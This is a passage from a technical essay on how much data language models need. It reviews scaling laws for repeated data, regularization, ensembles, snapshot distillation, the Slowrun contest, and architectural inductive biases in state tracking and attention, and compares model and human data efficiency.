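How many parameters each synapse counts as matters little, because Patel's limit already allows for infinitely many parameters. With the refit constants, 15 times more parameters would cut the data a compute-optimal model needs to reach the same loss by a factor of 3.9. At 150 trillion parameters and 200 million tokens, the size term of the predicted loss is 0.006 and the data term is 1.92. Counting each synapse as a thousand parameters would lower the predicted loss by less than 0.006.

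Size alone therefore cannot explain the gap if the Chinchilla law holds for brains. But the essay also suggests that the brain's learning procedure is tuned for large size and little data. This argument is stronger, though it depends on a better training method as well as on size.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, wrote in reply to the essay that the idea of the brain as a gigantic language model "hangs together" but is probably wrong. Brains keep learning throughout life and plan with a learned model of the world, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like transformer layers. If he is right, we can learn little about the brain from the transformer's exponents. That fits Patel's conclusion that people are on a different curve, but it does not show which of these differences matters for data efficiency.

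### Why the limit belongs to a training method

The formula compares an infinitely large model with a compute-optimal one trained the same way. It does not limit what a transformer could learn from the same data if it were trained differently.

Hoffmann and colleagues' definition of the data term includes their training method. They describe the term as the extra loss that comes from minimizing the loss on a sample instead of on all text, and from making only a single pass over that sample. They also warn that their results may depend on the dataset if training makes more than one pass. Their formula has no variable for regularization, so the constants include the effects of regularization.

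Lovelace and colleagues changed some of those constants by making weight decay ten times stronger while keeping the architecture the same. α hardly changed, but β rose from 0.43 to 0.53, B increased fivefold and E rose from 1.84 to 2.05. In single-pass training, the stronger weight decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget they examined, so a higher β does not by itself mean a better method.

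Still, a method that raised β without these side effects would save far more data than any increase in size. If β in the refit law rose from 0.366 to 0.5 and the other constants stayed the same, about 4 billion tokens would reduce the data term as much as 15 trillion do now. Nobody has shown such an improvement, though Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for models and training approaches with higher exponents.

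The derivation also applies the law at very large N and small D, where it is least reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs from their main fit because their losses were unusually high, and these runs had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla law is accurate for balanced combinations of size and data but is off by several percent at the extremes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the law's results on how to divide compute between size and data, but those results concern balanced models.

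### Reusing the same data

Training on the same text several times is the simplest way to get more from it. Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models to measure how well this works. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

They adapted the Chinchilla law by replacing D with an effective amount of data:

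$$D'=U+U\,R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of 15.4. Four passes over the same data are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique data. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.6 times as much, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16.4 times as much. A similar formula for parameters limits the effective size of a model to 6.3 times the compute-optimal size for its unique data.

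If both ceilings hold, training with unlimited passes and parameters would match single-pass, compute-optimal training on about ten times as much unique data. If the parameter ceiling isn't real, the savings from size and repetition would multiply to a factor of about 117 (7.1 × 16.4).

Lovelace and colleagues concluded that the ceiling on parameters was mostly an artefact. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken the basic constants of their law from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and these constants fit their own single-pass runs poorly. After Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants, the ceiling practically disappeared. But this does not make a 117-fold saving realistic, because the effective-data formula cannot represent overfitting, in which further training on the same text worsens predictions on new text.

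To include overfitting, Lovelace and colleagues count repeated tokens in full and add a separate penalty:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}}+P\,R^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

The penalty grows with the number of extra passes (R) and the size of the model (N), and shrinks with the amount of unique data (U). In the simplest version it is P·R·N/U, where P is the only new constant. With no repetition, R is zero, so the penalty is zero and the formula becomes the Chinchilla law.

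They fitted the law in two steps, using models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and up to 16 passes over the data. First they fitted E, A, B, α and β to 60 single-pass runs. Then they held these constants fixed and fitted the penalty to the runs with repetition, so that the penalty could not compensate for a poor fit to single-pass training. The effective-data law explained 58 percent of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, the one-constant penalty 95 percent, and the full version 99 percent.

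They also tested the law on new runs. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, the predicted optimum was 700 million parameters and ten passes under the Chinchilla law, and 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under theirs. The larger model reached a loss of about 2.88, compared with 3.02 for the smaller one.

An independent experiment supports a penalty of this kind. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a token in the second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. But about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same data, a result that no effective-data law can produce. With a fixed set of unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

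The penalty rules out combining unlimited model size with repeated data. For 200 million unique tokens and ordinary weight decay, Lovelace and colleagues' full formula predicts the lowest loss at about 300 million parameters and seven passes. Single-pass, compute-optimal training would need about 8.5 times as many tokens to match that loss. This saving is only slightly larger than the 7.9-fold saving from an infinitely large model that sees its data once, but it requires only a small model.

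Stronger regularization improves the result, because making weight decay ten times stronger reduced the simple penalty by about 70 percent. With the constants for strong weight decay, the best loss on 200 million tokens matches ordinary single-pass training on about ten times as much data. This figure is less certain, because the best model is somewhat larger than any in the repeated-data runs that Lovelace and colleagues used to fit the penalty.

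Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, went further and tuned the number of passes, weight decay and learning rate separately for each combination of model size and data. They used five sizes, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and 100 to 400 million unique tokens. The Chinchilla law implies that extra data lowers the loss equally for small and large models, but in their runs it helped large models more. Their SoftQ law allows for this:

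$$L-E=\left(A\,N^{-\rho}+B\,U^{-\rho/(1+\alpha)}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

The higher ρ is, the more the loss depends on whichever of size and data is scarcer. When Xu and colleagues fitted the laws without the 400-million-token runs and then predicted those runs, SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. SoftQ has no overfitting penalty because it describes the best loss after tuning. The penalty that Lovelace and colleagues measured therefore depends at least partly on keeping the training settings fixed.

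For an infinitely large model, Xu and colleagues' fit gives a loss of 0.306 + 2.249 U^(−0.125), with U in billions of tokens. At 100 million tokens this is 3.305, while their 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 3.347. Making that model infinitely large would help only as much as about 12 percent more data, because the 1.4-billion-parameter model already has 14 parameters for every unique token.

This fit is much less reliable for predictions at trillions of tokens. Its floor, E, is 0.306, compared with 1.82 in the Chinchilla refit. Differences in text and tokens may explain part of the gap. But Videau and colleagues also found that a low floor with slow improvement can fit the same runs about as well as a higher floor with faster improvement, so runs far from the floor can't show which is right.

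## Training methods that get more from a fixed dataset

If enlarging a well-tuned model adds so little, further gains from a fixed dataset must come from how training uses the data. Researchers have tested this by training transformers on a small amount of text with far more computation than usual for that much text.

### Stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues first trained transformers in the usual way, on 200 million tokens of web text with the standard weight decay of 0.1. They searched for the best number of passes over the data and the best learning rate at each model size. Their lowest loss was 3.75. Too many passes or too many parameters made predictions on new text worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

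Weight decay counters this by shrinking every parameter at each training step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.1, a parameter that gets no other updates takes about 7,000 steps to lose half its value, compared with about 200 steps at a weight decay of 3.2. A value therefore survives only if the text keeps reinforcing it, which favours patterns that recur across many documents over details that appear in only one.

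Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together, until no change to any one of them improved the model. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters to 3.2 for the two largest. With these settings the loss fell steadily as models grew, following

$$L=3.43+\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

where N is in billions of parameters. Doubling N halves the size term, whereas under the Chinchilla law it removes about a fifth. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that larger models pay off faster when training makes better use of the data.

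But when loss falls steeply with model size, the gains from size also run out sooner. At 1.4 billion parameters the size term is already below 0.04, so an infinitely large model would be barely better. The ordinary recipe would need 2.09 times as much data to match the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and 2.29 times as much to match the infinite one.

### Averaging several models

Kim and colleagues achieved a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size, by training several models on the same 200 million tokens and averaging their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each were enough. The models differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training data, and either difference alone gave most of the benefit.

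Large ensembles work best when each member makes about twice as many passes over the data and uses half the weight decay that would be best for a single model, although each member then overfits more. The next table gives each recipe's estimated loss asymptote, which is the loss it would approach with unlimited computation.

| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Loss asymptote | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
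| Standard, at its best size | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, one infinitely large model | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models, settings tuned for one | 3.34 | about 3.0 |
| The same, settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 | about 3.7 |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The two approximate multipliers are calculated from the curve Kim and colleagues fitted to the standard recipe, using a floor of 1.93 and an exponent of 0.235, the middle of the ranges they report. The other multipliers are theirs. The last one is an extrapolation, but they did train an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and its multiplier was 3.75.

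### Why averaging helps

Part of the explanation is in the penalty itself. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.1. Their penalties are 0.51 and 2.30, or 1.41 on average. The average of the two probabilities is 0.35, which has a penalty of only 1.05. This holds for any pair of probabilities, because

$$-\log\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\le\frac{-\log p_1-\log p_2}{2}$$

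Kim and colleagues averaged the scores that go into the softmax instead of the probabilities that come out. Either kind of averaging guarantees that an ensemble does no worse than its members do on average. The size of the gain depends on how much the members disagree, and there is no gain if their predictions are identical.

Models trained on the same text tend to agree on patterns with strong support in the text. They disagree more on what they learned by chance, such as which coincidences they memorized, and averaging cancels some of these errors. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) shows mathematically that, in a simplified kind of network, the variation between models grows during training and raises the error on new data. Averaging reduces that variation, so training can usefully continue for longer. This would explain why the best ensemble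 members in Kim and colleagues' experiments were individually overfitted.

Kim and colleagues favour another explanation, which Allen-Zhu and Li proposed in 2023. Data often contain several clues that are each enough for a good prediction. A single network tends to learn only one of them, while networks trained independently learn different ones. On this account, an ensemble does better because it combines more clues than any one member has learned. Cancelling the members' errors could also contribute.

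### Putting the ensemble back into one model

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. Kim and colleagues removed this overhead by distillation, which trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without any prompt, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter student on the mixture. The best model of that size trained directly had a loss of 3.57, while the ensemble reached 3.32 and the student 3.36, so the student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

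This is some of the clearest evidence that the training method caused the shortfall. Everything the student learned came from the same 200 million tokens, either directly or through models trained only on them. A transformer of that size could evidently represent a much better solution than direct training found.

Distillation even worked with a single teacher of the same size as the student. The student matched 3.43, the limit for one infinitely large model. This is surprising because the teacher's text adds no information to the original data, and other studies found that models get worse when they train on their own output. Keeping the real text in the mixture seems to prevent that. Kim and colleagues suggest that a student with new random starting parameters learns some clues the teacher missed, so the result resembles an ensemble of two models.

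### Whether the saving grows with the dataset

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. For each recipe, the best loss followed a curve of the form E + A/D^α, with α between 0.23 and 0.24 and E between 1.89 and 1.96. If E and α are really the same for every recipe, the data multiplier is

$$\frac{D_{\text{standard}}}{D_{\text{new}}}=\left(\frac{A_{\text{standard}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

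and does not depend on the amount of data. The fivefold saving would then persist for larger datasets, but it would not grow. The new recipe lowers the curve without making it steeper, and a steeper curve is what would save data by factors of thousands.

Because α is small, a modest reduction in loss is equivalent to a large increase in data. At 200 million tokens, the standard recipe's loss is 1.82 above the floor and the best combination's is 1.24 above it. That reduction of about a third in excess loss has the same effect as training the standard recipe on five times as much data. A thousandfold saving in data would require cutting the excess loss to about 0.36, a fifth of the standard recipe's.

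Kim and colleagues report a 17.5-fold reduction in data for further training on mathematical text, but the comparison behind it is weaker. Ordinary training on 4 billion tokens gave an average score of 30.6 percent on three mathematics benchmarks. Smaller batches (fewer tokens per update) raised the score to 34.5 percent, repeated passes to 35.8, and an ensemble of eight models to 40.6. The run on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent, but it used the original batch size. Smaller batches accounted for almost two fifths of the improvement on 4 billion tokens, and they might have helped the larger run as well.

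### Slowrun

In February 2026, the AI research group Q Labs launched a public contest to get the most from a fixed dataset. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) fixes the training data at 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Anyone can submit a program, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. One track has almost no limit on computation, while others allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a machine with eight H100 chips.

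*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) converts a loss into a data multiplier using a reference curve from Nanochat, a small language-model project. The curve shows the best loss among three sizes of Nanochat model at each of several amounts of data. For example, the curve reaches 3.046 with 1 billion tokens, so a contest entry with that loss has a multiplier of 10. The next table applies this curve to selected records from the unlimited track.

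| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Data multiplier | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One 2.7-billion-parameter model with strong regularization | 3.402 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 27 February | Average of eight such models | 3.264 | 5.2 | 54 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the one before | 3.126 | 8.0 | 128 |
| 19 March | Larger models, with some layers applied repeatedly | 3.045 | 10.1 | 704 |
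| 23 April | More models and several smaller changes | 3.001 | 12.1 | 2,176 |

Early accounts of the contest gave the first entry a multiplier of 2.4 instead of 3.9, which shows how much the figure depends on the reference used. The March record, which Q Labs announced as tenfold data efficiency, used an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total. Mandal and colleagues later reduced the loss to 2.987, which gives a multiplier of 12.9.

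These figures are higher than Kim and colleagues' 5.17, but the baselines differ. Kim and colleagues compared their recipe with one that already repeated the data as often as was useful, while the Nanochat reference makes only one pass. When Mandal and colleagues trained their own model in the ordinary way, one pass gave a loss of 3.802 and four passes gave 3.365, which correspond to multipliers of 2.3 and 4.0 on the Nanochat curve. A better-designed network and a few repeated passes therefore account for a factor of four, leaving a factor of about 3.2 for the more unusual methods.

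The contest also shows how much computation it can take to make up for less data. Between the first entry and the April record, the multiplier roughly tripled while chip time rose about 350-fold. Q Labs estimates that one hour on the eight-chip machine uses 100 times the computation of the one-pass reference, so the April record used about 27,000 times as much computation as a single pass over the same text. It matched a reference trained on 1.2 billion tokens. If the computation for a reference run grows in proportion to its data, the record used over 2,000 times as much computation as that run to match it with 1.1 billion fewer tokens.

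At this scale the bill is only about $4,000, at the price Q Labs quotes for the baseline, but a commercial developer could not multiply its spending by 2,000. Better methods have also helped at nearly constant cost. In the one-hour track, they lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months, which raises the multiplier from 3.9 to 6.1.

### Many models from one training run

Most of the compute for an ordinary ensemble goes into training every member from scratch. Mandal and colleagues' q0 method instead builds a snapshot ensemble by saving many usable models from each run.

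Training proceeds in cycles of two passes over the data. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate, so each update changes the parameters a lot. The rate then falls steadily to 8 percent of its peak, while weight decay rises from 70 percent to full strength. By the end of the cycle the model has settled on a good solution, and the program saves a copy, called a snapshot. It then adds a little random noise to the parameters and raises the learning rate again, which pushes the model towards a different solution.

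After eight cycles, each new snapshot also begins to learn from the one before. The program minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{text}}+\lambda T^{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{previous}}^{(T)}\,\|\,p_{\text{current}}^{(T)}\right)$$

The first part is the usual penalty for mispredicting the next token. The full program also adds a smaller penalty for the token after that. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities are from those of the previous snapshot. T, set to 1.2, slightly evens out both sets of probabilities before they are compared, and λ is 0.45. After "so long and thanks for", the text gives only one next word, "all". The previous snapshot also gives a probability for "that" and every other word, so the model learns more from each position than the single correct answer.

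In the last step, the program weights the snapshots so that the weighted average of their probabilities predicts about 132,000 tokens, which no snapshot trained on, as well as possible. If the user can run only eight snapshots, the program keeps the eight with the largest weights. In one test, only two of those eight were also among the eight with the lowest individual loss. The other six were worse alone but made different mistakes.

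Mandal and colleagues ran two such sequences of 64 cycles, for 128 snapshots and 256 passes in total. The loss was 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight independent models that made 32 passes each. The snapshot method matched the independent models after about 56 passes. Without the penalty for departing from the previous snapshot, the loss was 3.028, so the penalty accounted for more than half of the improvement over the independent models. The record loss of 2.987 took five sequences and 960 passes.

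Averaging snapshots helps even when training is short. In a run of four passes over the data, using four snapshots saved during the last pass lowered the loss from 3.365 to 3.326. Training four separate models for one pass each gave a much worse loss of 3.687. Averaging can remove differences between models, but it can't make up for things that none of them has learned.

Nearly all of these results come from one training run per setting. Mandal and colleagues say repeated runs differed by about 0.001 in spot checks, well below the differences above. A larger practical drawback is that q0 must run every snapshot it keeps to predict each token. Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling the ensemble into one model, as Kim and colleagues did, but have not tried it.

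### Molecules, DNA and crystals

A similar recipe has also worked on scientific data, which suggests that the gains don't depend on something peculiar to English web text. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, tested it on molecules written as strings of characters for atoms and bonds, DNA written as its four letters, and crystals written as files listing the positions of atoms. In each field they started from an established model and its training recipe. To match their results, that baseline would need up to 56 times as much unique data for molecules and 24 times as much for both DNA and crystals.

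The recipe combines snapshot ensembles with looping, which applies the same layers several times and so adds computation without adding parameters that could memorize the data. When Satheesh and colleagues removed one component at a time for molecules, they found that snapshot ensembles and looping produced most of the gain. Looping became more important as the dataset grew, while learning from the previous snapshot helped most when data was scarcest. Wilson (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, likewise found that looping acts as regularization when training repeats its data. Looping changes the architecture, although the network remains a transformer, so the 56 can't be attributed entirely to training methods.

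Large multipliers can also correspond to small differences in loss, because a baseline that improves very slowly with more data needs a great deal of it to close even a small gap. With 20 million unique tokens of molecular data, a baseline tuned for repetition had a loss of 0.6095. Single snapshots levelled off near 0.600, and the average of all 64 reached 0.5935, less than 3 percent below the baseline.

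The data savings also appear on practical tasks, so they are unlikely to be an artefact of measuring loss. After further training on labelled examples, the molecular models predicted chemical properties better than NovoMolGen on all eight tasks of a standard benchmark, with about 1/350 as much pretraining data. The DNA models matched HybriDNA with about 1/800 as much. NovoMolGen and HybriDNA differ from these models in more than their data, so the ratios do not measure the effect of the recipe alone.

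### A scaling law for ensembles

Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, present a scaling law that covers both repetition and averaging:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(UR)^{\beta}}+P(R-1)^{\delta}\left(\frac{N}{U^{\gamma}}\right)^{\kappa}-F\left(\frac{M-1}{M}\right)^{\mu}N^{-\nu}U^{-\epsilon}R^{-\rho}$$

U is the number of unique tokens, N is the size of each model, and M is the number of models in the ensemble. R now counts every pass over the data, including the first. The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, and the fourth is the overfitting penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. The last term is the gain from averaging, which is zero for a single model and rises towards a ceiling as M grows.

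Vegesna and colleagues fitted formulas for the best learning rate and weight decay at each combination of model size, amount of unique data and number of passes over it, whereas Lovelace and colleagues kept weight decay fixed. The best weight decay rises steeply with both model size and the number of passes. When Vegesna and colleagues used the formulas for runs with 16 times as much computation as those in the fit, the loss stayed within 0.01 of the best they could find.

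With these settings, the best model size keeps growing with computation, even if the dataset stays fixed. For 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 250 billion parameters. At 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, the new law gives more than a quadrillion parameters across all the models in the ensemble, nearly 7,000 times the Chinchilla figure. That much computation is about 2,700 times what it took to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B.

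Much of this parameter total probably consists of snapshots of the same networks. If every parameter had to be trained separately, 10²⁹ operations would be enough for fewer than two passes over the data, but the recipe calls for several passes per model. It also extrapolates to 5 trillion tokens, 100,000 times the 50 million used in one of the published fits for weight decay.

Like the LessWrong essay, Vegesna and colleagues point to the size of the human brain. By their count, it has 500,000 synapses for every token a person learns from, while Chinchilla has one parameter for every 20 tokens. They conclude from this ten-millionfold difference that current networks are far too small for their data, and that closing the gap could be an important step towards human data efficiency.

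The experiments give only limited support for that. In Kim and colleagues' fit, a single model with seven parameters per token is already within 0.04 of the loss it would have at infinite size. Adding models to an ensemble lowers the loss further, but that gain is limited under the new law. The 7,000 figure is a ratio of parameter counts, and the saving in data could be far smaller.

### How much of the human gap is left

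The smallest estimate of the gap between models and people, from Frank, was a factor of 2,500. Slowrun's 12.9-fold saving would reduce that to about 190, and would reduce Patel's lower figure of 50,000 to about 3,900. Even if text allowed the 56-fold saving found for molecules, the gaps would still be about 45 and 900. These savings cannot be combined with the sevenfold to tenfold saving from model size, because the models that produced them were already very large for their data. The Slowrun record, for example, used networks with 18 parameters for every token.

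These divisions are valid only if a multiplier measured on 100 million tokens also holds for trillions. Kim and colleagues' curves suggest it might, but the curves stop at 1.6 billion tokens, and Q Labs calls the question open.

Slowrun's training set has 100 million tokens, which is about as many words as an American child has encountered by adolescence, according to Wilcox and colleagues. After 960 passes over the data, Mandal and colleagues' best ensemble scored 49 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions that mostly have four options, so guessing would give about 25 percent. It scored 68 percent on PIQA, which asks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work, where guessing would give 50 percent. The comparison with a child is inexact because a child has also handled objects and gone to school.

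The benchmarks confirm that a lower loss brings some improvement in ability. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by loss alone and looked at benchmarks only at the end, when their best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9 percent on average. Average accuracy on three benchmarks gives a multiplier of 16 for Mandal and colleagues' record, slightly above the 12.9 from loss. The figure of 16 is rough, since an error of one percentage point in accuracy would move it to 13 or 19. All of these tests are short multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure how many examples a model needs to learn a new profession's work.

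## What attention assumes about data and what that costs in examples

Better training closes only part of the gap in data efficiency between models and people, so the architecture may account for some of the rest. Even when an architecture can represent the right solution, its inductive bias may not suit the data, and the network then needs many more examples to rule out the wrong solutions.

### A proof from image recognition

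Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that ordinary training needs far more examples for a fully connected image network than for a convolutional one, even if the fully connected network is wide enough to copy the convolutional one. A convolutional network reuses its detectors across the image, while a fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel. The fully connected network can copy the convolutional one if some of its weights are set to zero and others are made equal.

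The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose the pixels of every training and test image are shuffled in the same way. A fully connected network trained with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, would do just as well as before, because its random starting weights are drawn the same way for every pixel. So the network starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours.

In one of their tasks, the image is a row of d black pixels with two white ones, and the network must tell whether the white pixels touch or have one black pixel between them. By their bound, nine examples give a convolutional network a 99 percent chance of learning this perfectly, however long the row is. A fully connected network needs at least d/10 examples even to reach 25 percent error, or 1,000 examples for a row of 10,000 pixels, because what it learns about pixels 5 and 6 doesn't carry over to pixels 800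 and 801.

Plain gradient descent has a stronger symmetry, since a fully connected network trained with it would do equally well if the data were rotated so that every pixel became a mixture of all the others. A new input therefore affects the prediction only through its inner products with the training inputs. Suppose each input has d positions with a single nonzero entry, +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that entry. If no training input had its nonzero entry at the same position as the new input, every inner product is zero and the prediction is no better than chance. With fewer than d/2 examples, training has missed at least half of the positions, so the network is wrong at least a quarter of the time. A network with one weight shared by all positions would need only one example.

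A harder task is to determine whether the first or second half of the inputs has the larger sum of squares. For this, the fully connected network needs a number of examples proportional to d², while a convolutional one needs only a fixed number. Li and colleagues also found a sizeable gap on real photographs when the task was to identify the stronger of two colour channels.

For sequences, the corresponding question is whether a network can apply what it learns at one step to other steps. A recurrent network applies the same update rule to its state at every step, much as a convolutional network uses the same detector everywhere. A transformer also reuses its matrices at every position, but it uses them to look up information from the sequence. Attention doesn't account for token order unless developers add position information.

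### Keeping a running total

Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how this difference affects the number of examples needed to learn state tracking. They gave small networks lists of numbers and asked for the sum modulo m. In the list 2 1 0 3 4 modulo 5, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0, so the answer is 0. They also tested the networks on sequences of rearrangements of five objects, where the order of the steps matters. Both tasks are simple versions of following a chess game or the variables in a program.

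They presented the training data in three ways. With outcome supervision, the network reads the list and learns to output only the final 0. With chain of thought, it reads the whole list and then writes 2 3 3 1 0. With aligned chain of thought, it gives the running total as each number arrives, writing 2 after the first, 3 after the second, and so on.

To find the minimal sample size N*, they trained 15 networks at each candidate size, using three learning rates and five random seeds. A size counted as sufficient if at least one network brought its loss on unseen lists below 0.0001. They searched for the smallest sufficient size in at most 20 steps. Repeating this for nine values of m, four maximum lengths, three formats, three ways of choosing lengths and several architectures took more than 200,000 training runs. The test lists had the same mix of lengths as the training lists, so N* does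 not depend on whether a network can handle lists longer than those it was trained on.

The next table gives N* for addition modulo 5, with list lengths chosen evenly from two to the maximum. "Not learned" means even the largest training set, about 16 million lists, was not enough.

| Training format | Transformer, up to 5 numbers | LSTM, up to 5 | Transformer, up to 20 | LSTM, up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
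| Final answer only | 2,600 | 387 | Not learned | Not learned |
| Running totals after the list | 148 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 68,100 |
| Running total with each number | 671 | 153 | 2 million | 80 |

The second and third formats contain the same information, but the transformer needs far fewer examples to learn from the second. When it writes the totals after the list, it can look back at the last total and add one number. When it must give each total immediately, it has to work out the sum so far within a fixed number of layers.

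The LSTM, by contrast, is better suited to giving each total immediately, because its state can hold the total. When the totals come at the end, it must first store the whole list in its fixed-size state.

Without intermediate totals, the transformer learned only the smallest cases. It needed 549 examples to learn parity (addition modulo 2) on lists of up to ten bits, more than a quarter of all such lists. It never learned parity on lists of up to 20 bits this way.

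Some recurrent networks did much better. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested a state-space model, a recurrent network in which each new state is a linear function of the previous one. Their version multiplies the state by a full matrix that depends on the current input. It learned to add lists of up to 30 numbers modulo 5 when trained on 1,100 final answers. The researchers suggest that learning from outcomes could therefore be especially hard for transformers that control robots or computers, where long sequences of actions change the situation.

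### A separate solution for each length

When every list has the same length, the transformer needs about as many examples as the LSTM. For lists of exactly 30 numbers modulo 5, it needed 34 examples with chain of thought, while the LSTM needed 31 in its own best format. The transformer falls behind when lengths vary. As the maximum length rose from 5 to 20, the number of examples it needed grew from 148 to 1,700. The number the LSTM needed fell from 153 to 80, and to 47 at a maximum of 30, because longer lists gave it more steps to learn from.

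Ebrahimi and colleagues summarize this with a sharing factor:

$$\kappa=\frac{N^*_2+N^*_3+\dots+N^*_L}{N^*_{\text{joint}}}$$

κ is the total number of examples that separate networks need, one network for each length from 2 to L, divided by the number that a single network needs to learn all the lengths together. If learning one length helps with the others, κ is greater than 1. For the transformer with chain of thought and lists of up to ten numbers, κ was 0.28, so nine separate transformers would together have needed about a quarter of the data that one did. The LSTM and the full-matrix state-space model had a κ well above 1 in the other two formats. The pattern was the same for rearrangements of five objects.

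The chain-of-thought format may explain the transformer's low score. For lists of a given length, the next number to add is always the same distance back from where the network is writing. That distance changes with the length of the list, so a rule that works for ten numbers gives the wrong position for eleven.

In the other formats, a transformer can add neighbours in pairs, then add the results the same way. The list 2 1 0 3 4 becomes 3, 3 and 4, then 1 and 4, then 0. According to *T^2MLR* (2026), this is the shallowest method that transformers are known to learn for the hardest state-tracking tasks, and it takes about log₂ N layers for N steps. The pattern of additions depends on the length of the list, whereas a running total uses the same operation at every step.

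Another set of runs shows how little the transformer learned from shorter lists. The training data included every available list of one length before any of the next length. With chain of thought, the transformer needed about 1 million examples to learn parity for up to 20 bits. Only about 1.05 million lists of 2 to 19 bits exist, so it seems to have succeeded only around when training reached 20-bit lists.

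In its best format, the LSTM needed seven examples, too few to include any list longer than three bits. This may be partly luck, since only the best of 15 runs has to succeed. But the LSTM also learned to add up to 30 numbers modulo 5 from 235 examples, none with more than four numbers.

When Ebrahimi and colleagues doubled the length of the test lists, the transformer did practically no better than chance in any format. The LSTM stayed almost perfect for small values of m if it had been trained with a running total for each number. Similarly, *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* reports that a transformer learned to count modulo 2 and modulo 6 up to the length of its training sequences but no further. Recurrent networks whose updates depend on their current state kept counting correctly for 1,000 steps in every run.

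Recurrence alone does not guarantee this. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that the most popular form of recurrence cannot track state. Mamba, a widely used state-space model, changes each entry of its state separately instead of mixing the entries with a full matrix. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, Mamba shared only slightly more between lengths than the transformer did, and with chain of thought it did no better.

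### When the relevant token could be anywhere

On other data, attention has the advantage. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, studied a task in which every token carries some data and a list of q positions to look up. The correct output at position i is

$$y_i=g(x_{t_{i1}},\dots,x_{t_{iq}})$$

where x is the data at a position, t_i1 to t_iq are the positions that token i lists, and g is a fixed function the network must learn. Suppose q is 1 and g simply copies the value it finds. If four tokens carry the values 7, 3, 9 and 5 and point to positions 3, 1, 1 and 2, the correct outputs are 9, 7, 7 and 3. The next input has different pointers, so the network can't learn once and for all which positions matter.

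Attention can solve this directly. The query encodes the position to look up, each key encodes its token's position, and the matching token gets nearly all the weight. One attention operation, called a head, fetches one token. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with q heads can learn the task from a number of examples that barely depends on the sequence length N. With fewer than q heads, it can't learn the general task however much data it gets.

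A recurrent network has to carry all N values in its state, because a later token might point to any of them. So the state must grow almost in proportion to N, and the network also needs large weights to read out individual values. Memorizing a small training set takes much smaller weights. If training favours small weights, as it does with weight decay, the network will memorize the training set until the number of examples exceeds some power of N. The theorem does not give the exponent, so it can't be used to predict the gap for a particular sequence length.

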